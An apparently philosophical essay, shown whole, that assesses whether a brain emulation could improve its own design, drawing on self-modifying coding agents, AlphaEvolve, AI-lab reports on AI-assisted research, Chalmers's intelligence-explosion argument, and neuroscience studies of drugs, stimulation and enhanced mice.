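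The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a program that lets it run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent reads records of its own attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system tests the new version on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on 200 in total if it ranks among the best. The archive keeps mediocre agents too, because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. The score fell twice along the line of agents that led to the best agent.

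After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test based on real bug reports, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a test that covers several programming languages. The agents' changes to themselves included a tool for editing a few lines instead of a whole file, and a routine that made several attempts and used another model to choose the best. When the researchers had the original agent write every modification, scores improved at first but soon levelled off. The better agents therefore seem to have been better at improving agents, a small case of recursive self-improvement.

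People chose the tests and the rule for picking agents, and the language model itself never changed. The agents edited ordinary Python code, which a language model can read and largely understand, and this weakens the experiment as evidence against premise 4. It is better evidence that an unchanged mind can do much more with different tools and habits. A newer language model solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks in the winning program, compared with 19% in the original program. An emulated team could test its own working methods in a similar way without changing any neurons.

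The agents could not edit the procedure that turned test results into suggestions for improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too. Their agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. Procedures the agents had developed while reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots then helped them build better agents for grading mathematics. The language models were again frozen, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues do not claim to have shown improvement that speeds itself up.

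### AI that speeds up its own training

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that improves computer code, including code used to train its own language models. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes a function that scores any version. Google's Gemini models propose edits, and the function scores each result. The best versions go into a database, and the models build on them in later edits.

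| What AlphaEvolve changed | Result | How engineers checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Recovered 0.7% of Google's computing resources | Simulations of past workloads, then measurements in use |
| Code that divides up large matrix multiplications | 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% | Timing on real chips |
| Arithmetic circuit for a new AI chip | Fewer bits, same function | Verification tools and review by chip designers |
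| Code for attention, a central operation in language models | 32% faster | Random inputs, then expert review |

Two of these changes made code run faster, one put idle computing resources to use, and the circuit change was meant to save chip area and power. None changed how Gemini reasons, so none was a design gain. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each improvement cycle takes months. If every cycle cut training time by 1%, halving it would take 69 cycles, or about 17 years at one cycle every three months.

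The data-centre rule is short enough to explain. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing power that a job needs, and m the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

−(c + m + c/m + m/c).

The rule gives a score of −2.4 to a machine on which the job needs 20% of the processing power and 20% of the memory. It gives −4.75 to a machine on which the job needs 10% of the processing power and 40% of the memory, so the job goes to the first machine. This avoids filling a machine's memory while its processors are idle. Engineers preferred the rule to a neural network partly because they could understand it. However, they understood it only after the search had found it, whereas Premise 4 requires understanding to come first.

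Writing the scoring function can be the hardest part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Those experts could at least recognise a valid solution. A score for improving an emulation's scientific judgement would be much harder to write.

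### What the leading laboratories report

The leading laboratories also use AI to develop their next language models, and in this case the model itself changes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the program faster without breaking it. Claude achieved an average speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. These figures depend on how much room for improvement the starting program leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading them as speedups of real training.

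A group of Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the performance gap closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents devised all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

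ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026) reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development by August 2026, up from none in February. "Leading" means Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, judged the ideas and results, and decided which systems to scale up or release. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that the agents did three days of work for every day a human researcher worked. The agents' abilities were uneven, though. In November, according to OpenAI figures cited by Udinmwen (2026) in *AI agents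 ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

It is unclear how much faster all this makes the research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, argued that eight times as much code implied that each Anthropic researcher's output had more than doubled, provided the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagreed. In August Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Both estimates could be right, because researchers who get twice as much done may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre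 at Georgetown University, describes the evidence as patchy, mostly voluntary and insufficient for forecasting.

For premise 4, the method behind these results matters more than the exact speed. Anthropic describes most progress in AI as routine: "we scale something up, see what breaks, fix it, and try again". With growing help from AI, people have used this method to make a long series of increasingly capable minds, though nobody involved could explain how those minds reason. Premise 4 is therefore false as a general rule.

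### What a scanned brain lacks

A defender of the argument can adopt a narrower premise, that to improve a mind, a designer must understand either the mind or the process that produces it. AI developers wrote their training programs and know a good deal about how changes to those programs affect the resulting AI. The makers of an emulation, however, would have copied a brain, which is the product of a process that nobody wrote.

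Hall recounts an idea of Alan Turing's that helps explain the difference. In 1950 Turing estimated that writing an adult mind by hand would take sixty programmers fifty years. He suggested programming a child's mind instead and educating it. He hoped a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". Deep learning resembles this plan because developers write a fairly short program and let training fill in the weights. If they want a different mechanism, they can start again with a blank network. A scan of an adult brain already contains what that person has learned, so starting again would mean raising a different person.

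Evolution worked on the genes that direct a brain's growth, so it could start again in every generation. Hall thought evolution should have stalled at single-celled life, as early self-improving programs stalled, unless something kept the search manageable as organisms became more complex. He quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who was puzzled that small genetic changes can produce so many interesting changes in an animal. A mutation might enlarge the whole cortex, and the growing brain would wire up the extra cells as it formed them. An engineer making the same change in an emulated adult would have to place billions of cells and choose their connections. She could also sequence the person's genes, but nobody can simulate how genes build a brain.

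She might try to train the adult brain directly. An emulation is a program with many adjustable numbers, and the builders of the fly-vision model set the unknown ones by training. But the calculation of slopes may fail in a human brain if its activity is chaotic. Suppose the effect of a tiny disturbance doubles every 50 milliseconds. It grows by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million, in one second, and by about 10⁶⁰ in ten seconds if nothing stops it. The slopes grow just as fast, so they are useless for deciding which connections to change to improve performance on a problem that takes an hour. AI developers avoid this difficulty by choosing architectures that keep the slopes manageable.

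Without usable gradients, the engineer could change one connection at a time and measure the effect. For a hundred trillion connections, she would need a hundred trillion runs to get the information that an artificial neural network's training program calculates from a single batch of text. Her other option is to select among altered copies, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

Finding a score to optimise would be easier for her. Developers train language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and she could give an emulation the same problems. But each attempt would take far more computation. A language model with a hundred billion weights needs about 2 × 10¹¹ operations to process a word. Even at the roadmap's lowest estimate, an emulation reading at 250 words a minute needs about 2.4 × 10¹⁷, roughly a million times as many.

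Enlarging the brain may be more promising than changing it at random. In 2015 Tianqi Chen, Ian Goodfellow and Jonathon Shlens enlarged trained networks by duplicating units and dividing the strength of each unit's outgoing connections among its copies, so that the network gave the same answers as before. Further training then allowed the copies to develop different functions. An engineer could similarly duplicate an emulation's neurons without knowing what any of them did. The enlarged brain should think as it did before, and would become more capable only if it learned to use the extra neurons. Nobody knows whether an adult brain would do that, but the experiment would be far safer than random changes because it starts from a brain that works.

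### What an emulation could still learn

The brain's ability to learn is a kind of training procedure, and a faithful emulation would keep it. A student who learns calculus changes many synapses without knowing where they are. People have also invented writing, algebra and controlled experiments, each of which let ordinary brains solve problems that earlier generations could not. A team of emulated people could keep inventing such methods, as the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine did when they improved their tools and routines.

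These gains come from giving the existing design more time and better teaching, so they don't count as design gains here. They might still be enough if human learning has no upper limit. Hall suggested that an average mind, sped up, might simply get a lot of work done, while a sped-up mind with an IQ of 140 or 200 might improve itself exponentially. He gave little evidence for such a threshold. The people with the highest IQs today do not show runaway improvement, though they have not had centuries to work or copies of themselves to work with.

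### Building a successor instead

As Bishop's objection suggested, an emulated researcher could also train a new AI instead of modifying her own brain. Deep learning has made this possibility much more concrete since he wrote in 2012, because she wouldn't need to understand that AI any better than today's developers understand theirs.

In one sense she would not be improving her own design, because building the new AI would leave her exactly as clever as before, and her methods would not make the next emulation any cleverer either. But this strict standard would also exclude much of what AI companies call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic defines the term as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. The successor may be a newly trained network that shares none of the old model's weights, and building it does not improve the old model.

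It may be more useful to ask whether the whole laboratory is improving, including its researchers, computers and existing AI. In his reply to Loosemore and Goertzel, Bishop expected any intelligence explosion to come from teams of machines with different kinds of expertise, rather than from one machine working on itself. A team that included an emulation could become steadily more capable while the emulation's own mind stayed the same. This would still not guarantee an explosion because, as Hall pointed out, a mind that can build its equal cannot necessarily build something better, or keep doing so.

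An emulated researcher's contribution would depend on what AI can already do when she is first run. At the roadmap's lowest estimate of the computing needed, one of the largest data centres of 2026 could run about 1,000 emulations at human speed. Anthropic alone had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering in August 2026, according to ABC News. A laboratory would have little reason to use its computing for emulations unless they were much better than AI at something important.

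For now, an emulated researcher's advantage over AI might be her judgement about which research to pursue. In one study, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Claude's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred Claude's suggestion only about 20% of the time. The first figure had risen from 51% in about five months, so this advantage might disappear before anyone can emulate a researcher.

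Whether an emulation improves itself or helps to build a new AI may matter little to someone worried about an intelligence explosion, because either could start one. Building a new AI could even be more dangerous, since it would not begin with a human's values. A government that banned emulations from editing their own brains but let them train AI would leave open what looks like the easier route.

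## How much room for improvement the human brain leaves

If the human brain is already close to the best that a design of its kind can do, an emulation that could understand and edit every part of its brain, and test edits endlessly, might still not become much more intelligent. The success of AI developers in improving their networks is only weak evidence that an emulation could improve itself, because those networks started far below human ability and had plenty of room to improve.

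### Limits, peaks and shrinking gains

Chalmers considers the possibility that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be. He thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached such a limit so recently. A harder idea to dismiss is that people are at a *local maximum*, a design that every small change makes worse, even though some very different design would be better. A walker who refuses to go downhill is similarly stuck at the top of a low hill, even if she can see a higher mountain.

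Chalmers doubts that a local maximum would stop progress, because a mind can vary in so many ways that at least one small change would probably improve it. Designers can also "hill-leap", which means spotting a promising but very different design and building it directly. But natural selection has acted on small genetic changes for millions of years and has already kept many of the useful ones. An emulation's best hope is to make changes that no mutation could make, such as adjusting the synapses in only one small circuit. Hill-leaping would avoid the local maximum, but choosing which distant design to build requires design-level understanding.

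Even if there is plenty of room above the human level, each gain may be smaller than the last. Chalmers's case for an intelligence explosion depends on his proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He describes how it could fail. A 10% increase might lead to a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The total would then approach

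1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … ≈ 1.21,

so the process would stall at about 21% above its starting point, however many generations it ran.

| Size of each gain | Level after 10 generations | Level in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 2.6 times the start | no limit |
| 90% of the previous gain | 1.9 times | 2.65 times |
| Half of the previous gain | 1.21 times | 1.21 times |

If each generation improved on the last by 10%, the 49th would exceed 100 times the starting level. If each gain were instead a fixed fraction of the previous gain, total improvement would have a ceiling, even if that fraction were only slightly below 1. If the gains were 10% divided by the generation number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), there would be no ceiling, but doubling the starting level would take more than 600 generations.

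Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. Each neutron released in a pile of uranium leads, on average, to k more. If k is below 1, any burst of neutrons dies away, and if k is above 1, it grows. In the first artificial chain reaction, at Chicago in 1942, k was only 1.0006, but the number of neutrons still doubled every two minutes. For a mind that improves itself, k is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. In Chalmers's shrinking example, k is one half.

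One argument for a low k is that many problems need exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance. Suppose that a million units of mental work raise performance to log₁₀(1,000,000), or 6 units. Adding those 6 units to the original million raises performance to only 6.000003. Yudkowsky expects better returns, partly because human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He calls this comparison greatly oversimplified. It is also weak evidence about progress beyond the human level, because it covers only progress up to that level, under selection that may have grown stronger along the way.

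Chalmers, too, suspects that the gains would grow. He argues that Alan Turing was only modestly more able than an average person, yet he designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing important. According to Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad replied that this is evidence about one moment, whereas an explosion needs Chalmers's thesis to hold generation after generation. Turing also designed computers, not a mind more intelligent than his own. According to another *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, he adds that the number of transistors on a chip rose 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

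These percentages are hard to interpret because intelligence has no agreed unit. An IQ score only ranks a person against other people, so a score of 110 does not mean 10% more intelligence than a score of 100. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He restricts it to measures that match people's ordinary sense of what counts as much more intelligent.

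### Why evolution has not already made the change

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose a test for any suggested improvement to a human being. If it is such a good idea, they ask, "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" They compare evolution to a great engineer whose work an amateur is unlikely to improve, then look for cases where the comparison does not hold. They find three kinds of answer to their question.

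The trade-offs that shaped the brain have changed since people evolved as hunter-gatherers, so a feature whose drawbacks outweighed its benefits then may be worth having now. Adding such a feature may not require the ability to design a brain, just as an amateur who could never build a car can still fit one with winter tyres.

Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, but people want other things as well, a mismatch called *value discordance*. Greater mathematical ability might be worth having even if it never helped anyone raise more children.

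*Evolutionary restrictions.* Evolution could not have made some changes at all, such as adding silicon chips to help an animal's neurons. Other changes would have to pass through a worse stage first. People might be better off without an appendix, but a smaller appendix is more likely to become infected, so selection cannot shrink it away gradually. Useful mutations also spread slowly. One that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 230,000 years to spread from one in ten thousand copies of a gene to half of them.

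If nobody can find an answer of any of these kinds, Bostrom and Sandberg advise suspicion, because the change probably has a hidden drawback. They don't rule the change out, though, since a good trial can show that it works before anyone knows why it didn't evolve. Experimenters choosing edits to test on copies could use this question to pick better candidates than they would at random.

### Limits that an emulation escapes

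The brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy. In a newborn, it uses about 60%. A baby's head also has to fit through its mother's pelvis, which has to be narrow enough for her to walk efficiently. Bostrom and Sandberg conclude that somewhat larger or more active brains might have been a disadvantage on balance for hunter-gatherers but might be an advantage today.

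An emulation has no skull, no mother and no need to find food, so it passes this test easily. It still needs energy, though. A living brain runs on about 20 watts, while the data centre that could run 1,000 emulations at the roadmap's lowest estimate would use several hundred megawatts, or hundreds of kilowatts per emulation. A larger emulated brain would use even more.

Signal speed is another physical limit. Many nerve fibres take 10 milliseconds or more to carry a signal from one side of the brain to the other. Thicker fibres are faster, but they take up more space. In an emulation, each delay is a number in a file, and an engineer could halve it without thickening the fibre. But if she changed only the delays, circuits that have adjusted to them might stop working together. Speeding up everything in proportion would make the same mind run faster.

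An adult emulation gains little at first from escaping the limits that skull size and food supply place on brain growth. The brain it copies grew under those limits, and removing them afterwards does not enlarge the copy.

### Trade-offs that software does not remove

Some trade-offs come from the problems that a mind has to solve. Consider a mathematician who has several possible approaches to a proof. After t minutes on one approach, she has had a fraction F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) of the ideas it will ever give her. Switching to another approach takes T = 5 minutes. Her ideas come fastest when she chooses t to maximise

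F(t) / (t + T),

which in this case means switching after about 2.9 minutes. If she switches after half that time, or after twice that time, ideas come about 14% more slowly. Biologists use the same calculation to predict when an animal will leave one patch of food for the next.

Strengthening her concentration would help if she had been giving up too soon, but beyond the best point it would make her perform worse. Running her brain faster does not solve this, because her thinking and her switching speed up together. Copies could partly solve it, since a project could make one copy more persistent and another more restless and let them share what they find.

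Memory has a similar trade-off. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man called Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits. Shereshevskii found faces hard to recognise because he noticed and remembered every change of expression. A person with an ordinary memory forgets most of that detail and remembers what stays the same. Perfect recall might similarly harm an emulation's ability to generalise, even if it had ample storage.

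Where evolution has balanced two abilities, any further improvement in one should be outweighed by the loss in the other. But that balance suited people who tracked animals and watched for enemies, and an emulated mathematician has different needs. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest that people might do well to have more cortex for handling abstract symbols, even if it left them less able to smell or detect movement. They were considering genetic changes made before birth. In an adult emulation, the neurons that process smells have adapted to that task over decades, and an engineer could not make them do algebra just by relabeling them.

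Other trade-offs arise only because a single gene can have several effects. One version of the gene *APOE* raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but protects against diarrhoea in childhood, and may also help the young brain to develop. Natural selection could only act on these effects together. An emulation's engineer could try to imitate one without the others, so she may find improvements that natural selection could not.

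### What larger brains and gene variants are worth

People with larger brains do slightly better on intelligence tests. A 2015 meta-analysis put the correlation between brain volume and IQ at 0.24. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) got the same figure in a meta-analysis of more than 26,000 people, *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports a correlation of 0.276 in a single large British sample. The first study to use brain scanners had reported 0.51, but later and larger studies found weaker correlations.

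With a correlation of 0.24, a brain two standard deviations larger than average, which is roughly a fifth more volume, predicts an IQ about

2 × 0.24 × 15 ≈ 7 points

above average. Brain volume accounts for only about 6% of the differences between people. The figure is a prediction about whole people, and does not by itself show that enlarging anyone's brain would raise their score.

Genetic studies suggest that brain size has some effect on intelligence. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019), in *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence*, found that the correlation between the two also holds between siblings, who share a home and parents. Lee and Morris (2025) describe a further test. If larger brains make people more intelligent, then gene variants that enlarge the brain should also raise IQ, while many variants that raise IQ will work in some other way. As predicted, all 24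 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume shifted IQ in the same direction, but only 151 of the 243 variants linked to IQ did the same for brain volume.

Korologou-Linden, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023) used genes in a similar way in *The bidirectional effects between cognitive ability and brain morphology*. They estimated that a one standard deviation increase in the volume inside the skull raises cognitive ability by 0.22 standard deviations, or about 3 IQ points. They also found that cognitive ability affects brain size.

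Brain volume may matter only because it correlates with something else. Lee and Morris note that the pattern weakens as researchers add more variants, and they suggest that the real cause may be the number of neurons in certain regions. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* points out that men have larger brains than women on average, but the sexes differ little or not at all in average intelligence. Elephant brains, a more extreme case, contain about three times as many neurons as ours, but nearly all are in the cerebellum, and the elephant cortex has only about a third as many neurons as the human cortex.

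Sotala notes that brain size is linked to ability in people, in rats and across species, and takes this as a reason to think that more parallel computing power could make a digital mind more intelligent. Such a mind might, for instance, follow more trains of thought at once. Extra processors would only run an emulation's existing neurons faster, however. To hold more in mind, the emulation would need more neurons or different wiring.

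Genetic differences between people account for at least half of the variation in intelligence, but they consist of a very large number of variants with tiny effects. Even the strongest common variants seem to add only a fraction of an IQ point. Suppose that 1,000 such variants, each present in half of all copies of its gene, together explain half of the variation in IQ. Each favourable copy then adds about 0.47 points. An average person has 1,000 of the 2,000 possible favourable copies, so somebody with all of them would score about 474 points above average if the effects added up.

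The calculation suggests that small genetic changes could still improve human intelligence. Selection has probably been too weak and too slow to combine the favourable variants, and some of them may have drawbacks that nobody has noticed. The number itself is not a literal estimate, because IQ tests mean nothing at such a level and the variants' effects would surely interfere with one another long before then.

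An emulation would find it hard to get these gains, because many of the genetic variants act while the brain is growing. Engineers could more easily imitate variants that change how mature synapses work, if they knew which ones those were. They would have to combine dozens of small adjustments to match the difference between an average student and a good one.

### Drugs and electrical stimulation

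Drugs are the easiest of these changes for an emulation to imitate, because they act on an adult brain within hours, but they do very little for healthy people. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of three stimulants. Methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved performance by 0.21 standard deviations overall, with larger effects on recall and sustained attention. Modafinil, which keeps people awake, improved it by 0.12. Amphetamine had no reliable effect.

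These trials mostly used short, simple tasks. In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people a harder one, choosing the most valuable set of items that would fit within a weight limit. On each of the same three drugs, people spent more time and tried more moves, but they were no more likely to find the best set, and the sets they chose were worth less. Those who had done well on a placebo often fell below average on methylphenidate. In 2005 Randall, Shneerson and File found that modafinil helped only the volunteers with lower IQs. These findings are discouraging for emulations, because the first people chosen for copying would probably be unusually able already.

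An emulation could avoid a drug's effects on the heart and liver, but not its effects on the rest of the brain. Bostrom and Sandberg single out modafinil, which keeps people awake, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what else it does. A faithful emulation would also need sleep.

Results from electrical stimulation depend on the method. Jared Horvath and colleagues found in 2015 that single sessions of weak direct current had no reliable effect on healthy people's thinking. Alternating current, which experimenters can match to the brain's own rhythms, looks more promising. In 2022 Shrey Grover and colleagues gave older adults 20 minutes of it a day for four days, and their memory for word lists was still better a month later. Younger and more able people may have less to gain.

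An experimenter could stimulate an emulation far more precisely than a patient's brain, by adding current to any chosen neuron at any moment. Experiments on cadavers suggest that about three quarters of the current applied to the scalp never reaches the brain, and the rest spreads widely. Stimulation may therefore be able to do more than its small effects in people suggest, but precise control would help only an experimenter who knew which neurons to stimulate and when.

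### Mice that learn faster

Researchers can make changes in mice that they would never attempt in people. In 1999 Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues bred mice with extra NR2B, a component of the receptors that detect when two connected neurons are active together. Receptors with more NR2B stay open longer, which makes it easier for the connection to strengthen. Young animals have more NR2B than adults. The altered mice remembered objects for longer, learned a water maze faster, and learned and unlearned fears more quickly.

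In these mice, one change to one type of molecule improved several kinds of learning. This seems to be a clear exception to the rule that simple improvements have already evolved, but two years later Feng Wei, Min Zhuo and colleagues reported that the same kind of mouse suffered more from lasting pain after an injury. A mouse in the wild might also be worse off if it learned too readily from meaningless events.

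An emulation could copy the NR2B experiment fairly directly. If the model includes these receptors, an engineer can make them stay open longer in one region without changing the pain pathways. If it uses simpler neurons, she can change the rule for strengthening connections. Either way, the result would probably be a person who learned some things faster. The mice learned faster and remembered better, but the experiments didn't test whether they could solve kinds of problems that ordinary mice can't.

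In 2013 Xiaoning Han, Maiken Nedergaard and colleagues transplanted human cells into newborn mice. The cells grew into glia, which support neurons and influence their signals. Human astrocytes, one type of glia, are much larger and more complex than those of mice. When the mice grew up, their synapses strengthened more easily, and they learned their way through mazes and acquired fears faster than mice that had received mouse cells.

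This experiment is much less useful to an emulation, because the brain it was copied from already had human glia and nobody has a better kind to copy. The transplanted cells also spread through a brain that was still developing. But people who build emulations often leave glia out of their models, and the result suggests that they may be omitting something that affects learning.

### Adding neurons to an adult brain

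Enlarging an emulated brain by duplicating its neurons would at first leave the mind unchanged. Any benefit would have to come from what the new neurons learned afterwards.

An experiment on adult mice suggests that the brain leaves some room for improvement. Adult mice keep producing neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, but most of these cells soon die. In 2011 Amar Sahay, René Hen and colleagues prevented the deaths, which left the mice with more young neurons. The mice became better at telling apart two similar places, only one of which was dangerous, but did no better on several other tests of learning.

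The benefit was narrow, and it came in a region that can take in new cells. Over weeks, the young neurons grew branches and formed connections with other neurons without an engineer having to plan it. Most of the human cortex adds few or no neurons in adulthood, so an emulation's engineers could not rely on the same process there.

Adults may also be poor at learning to use new equipment. Cochlear implants, which send sound signals to the nerve of the inner ear, let many children born deaf learn to understand speech if they receive the implants early. Adults who were born deaf and never learned to hear usually gain much less from the same device. Their brains developed without sound, and the regions that would have processed it now serve other functions or never matured.

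It may be possible to restore some of a young brain's flexibility. In 2002 Tommaso Pizzorusso and colleagues dissolved part of the molecular mesh that surrounds neurons in the visual cortex of adult rats. When they then closed one of a rat's eyes, its cortex began responding more to the open eye, as normally happens only in young animals. An emulation could imitate this by changing the rules for how its synapses adjust. But that could also loosen old connections, and an emulation made as adaptable as an infant might forget what it had learned.

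An emulation could try adding neurons to a copy of itself. At a thousand times human speed, ten years of relearning would take the copy less than four days. If relearning worked as well in an adult as in a child, the extra neurons might eventually add several IQ points, as they seem to do in people born with larger brains. Nobody has tested whether the benefit would keep growing in a brain two or ten times the normal size, because no human brain that large has ever existed.
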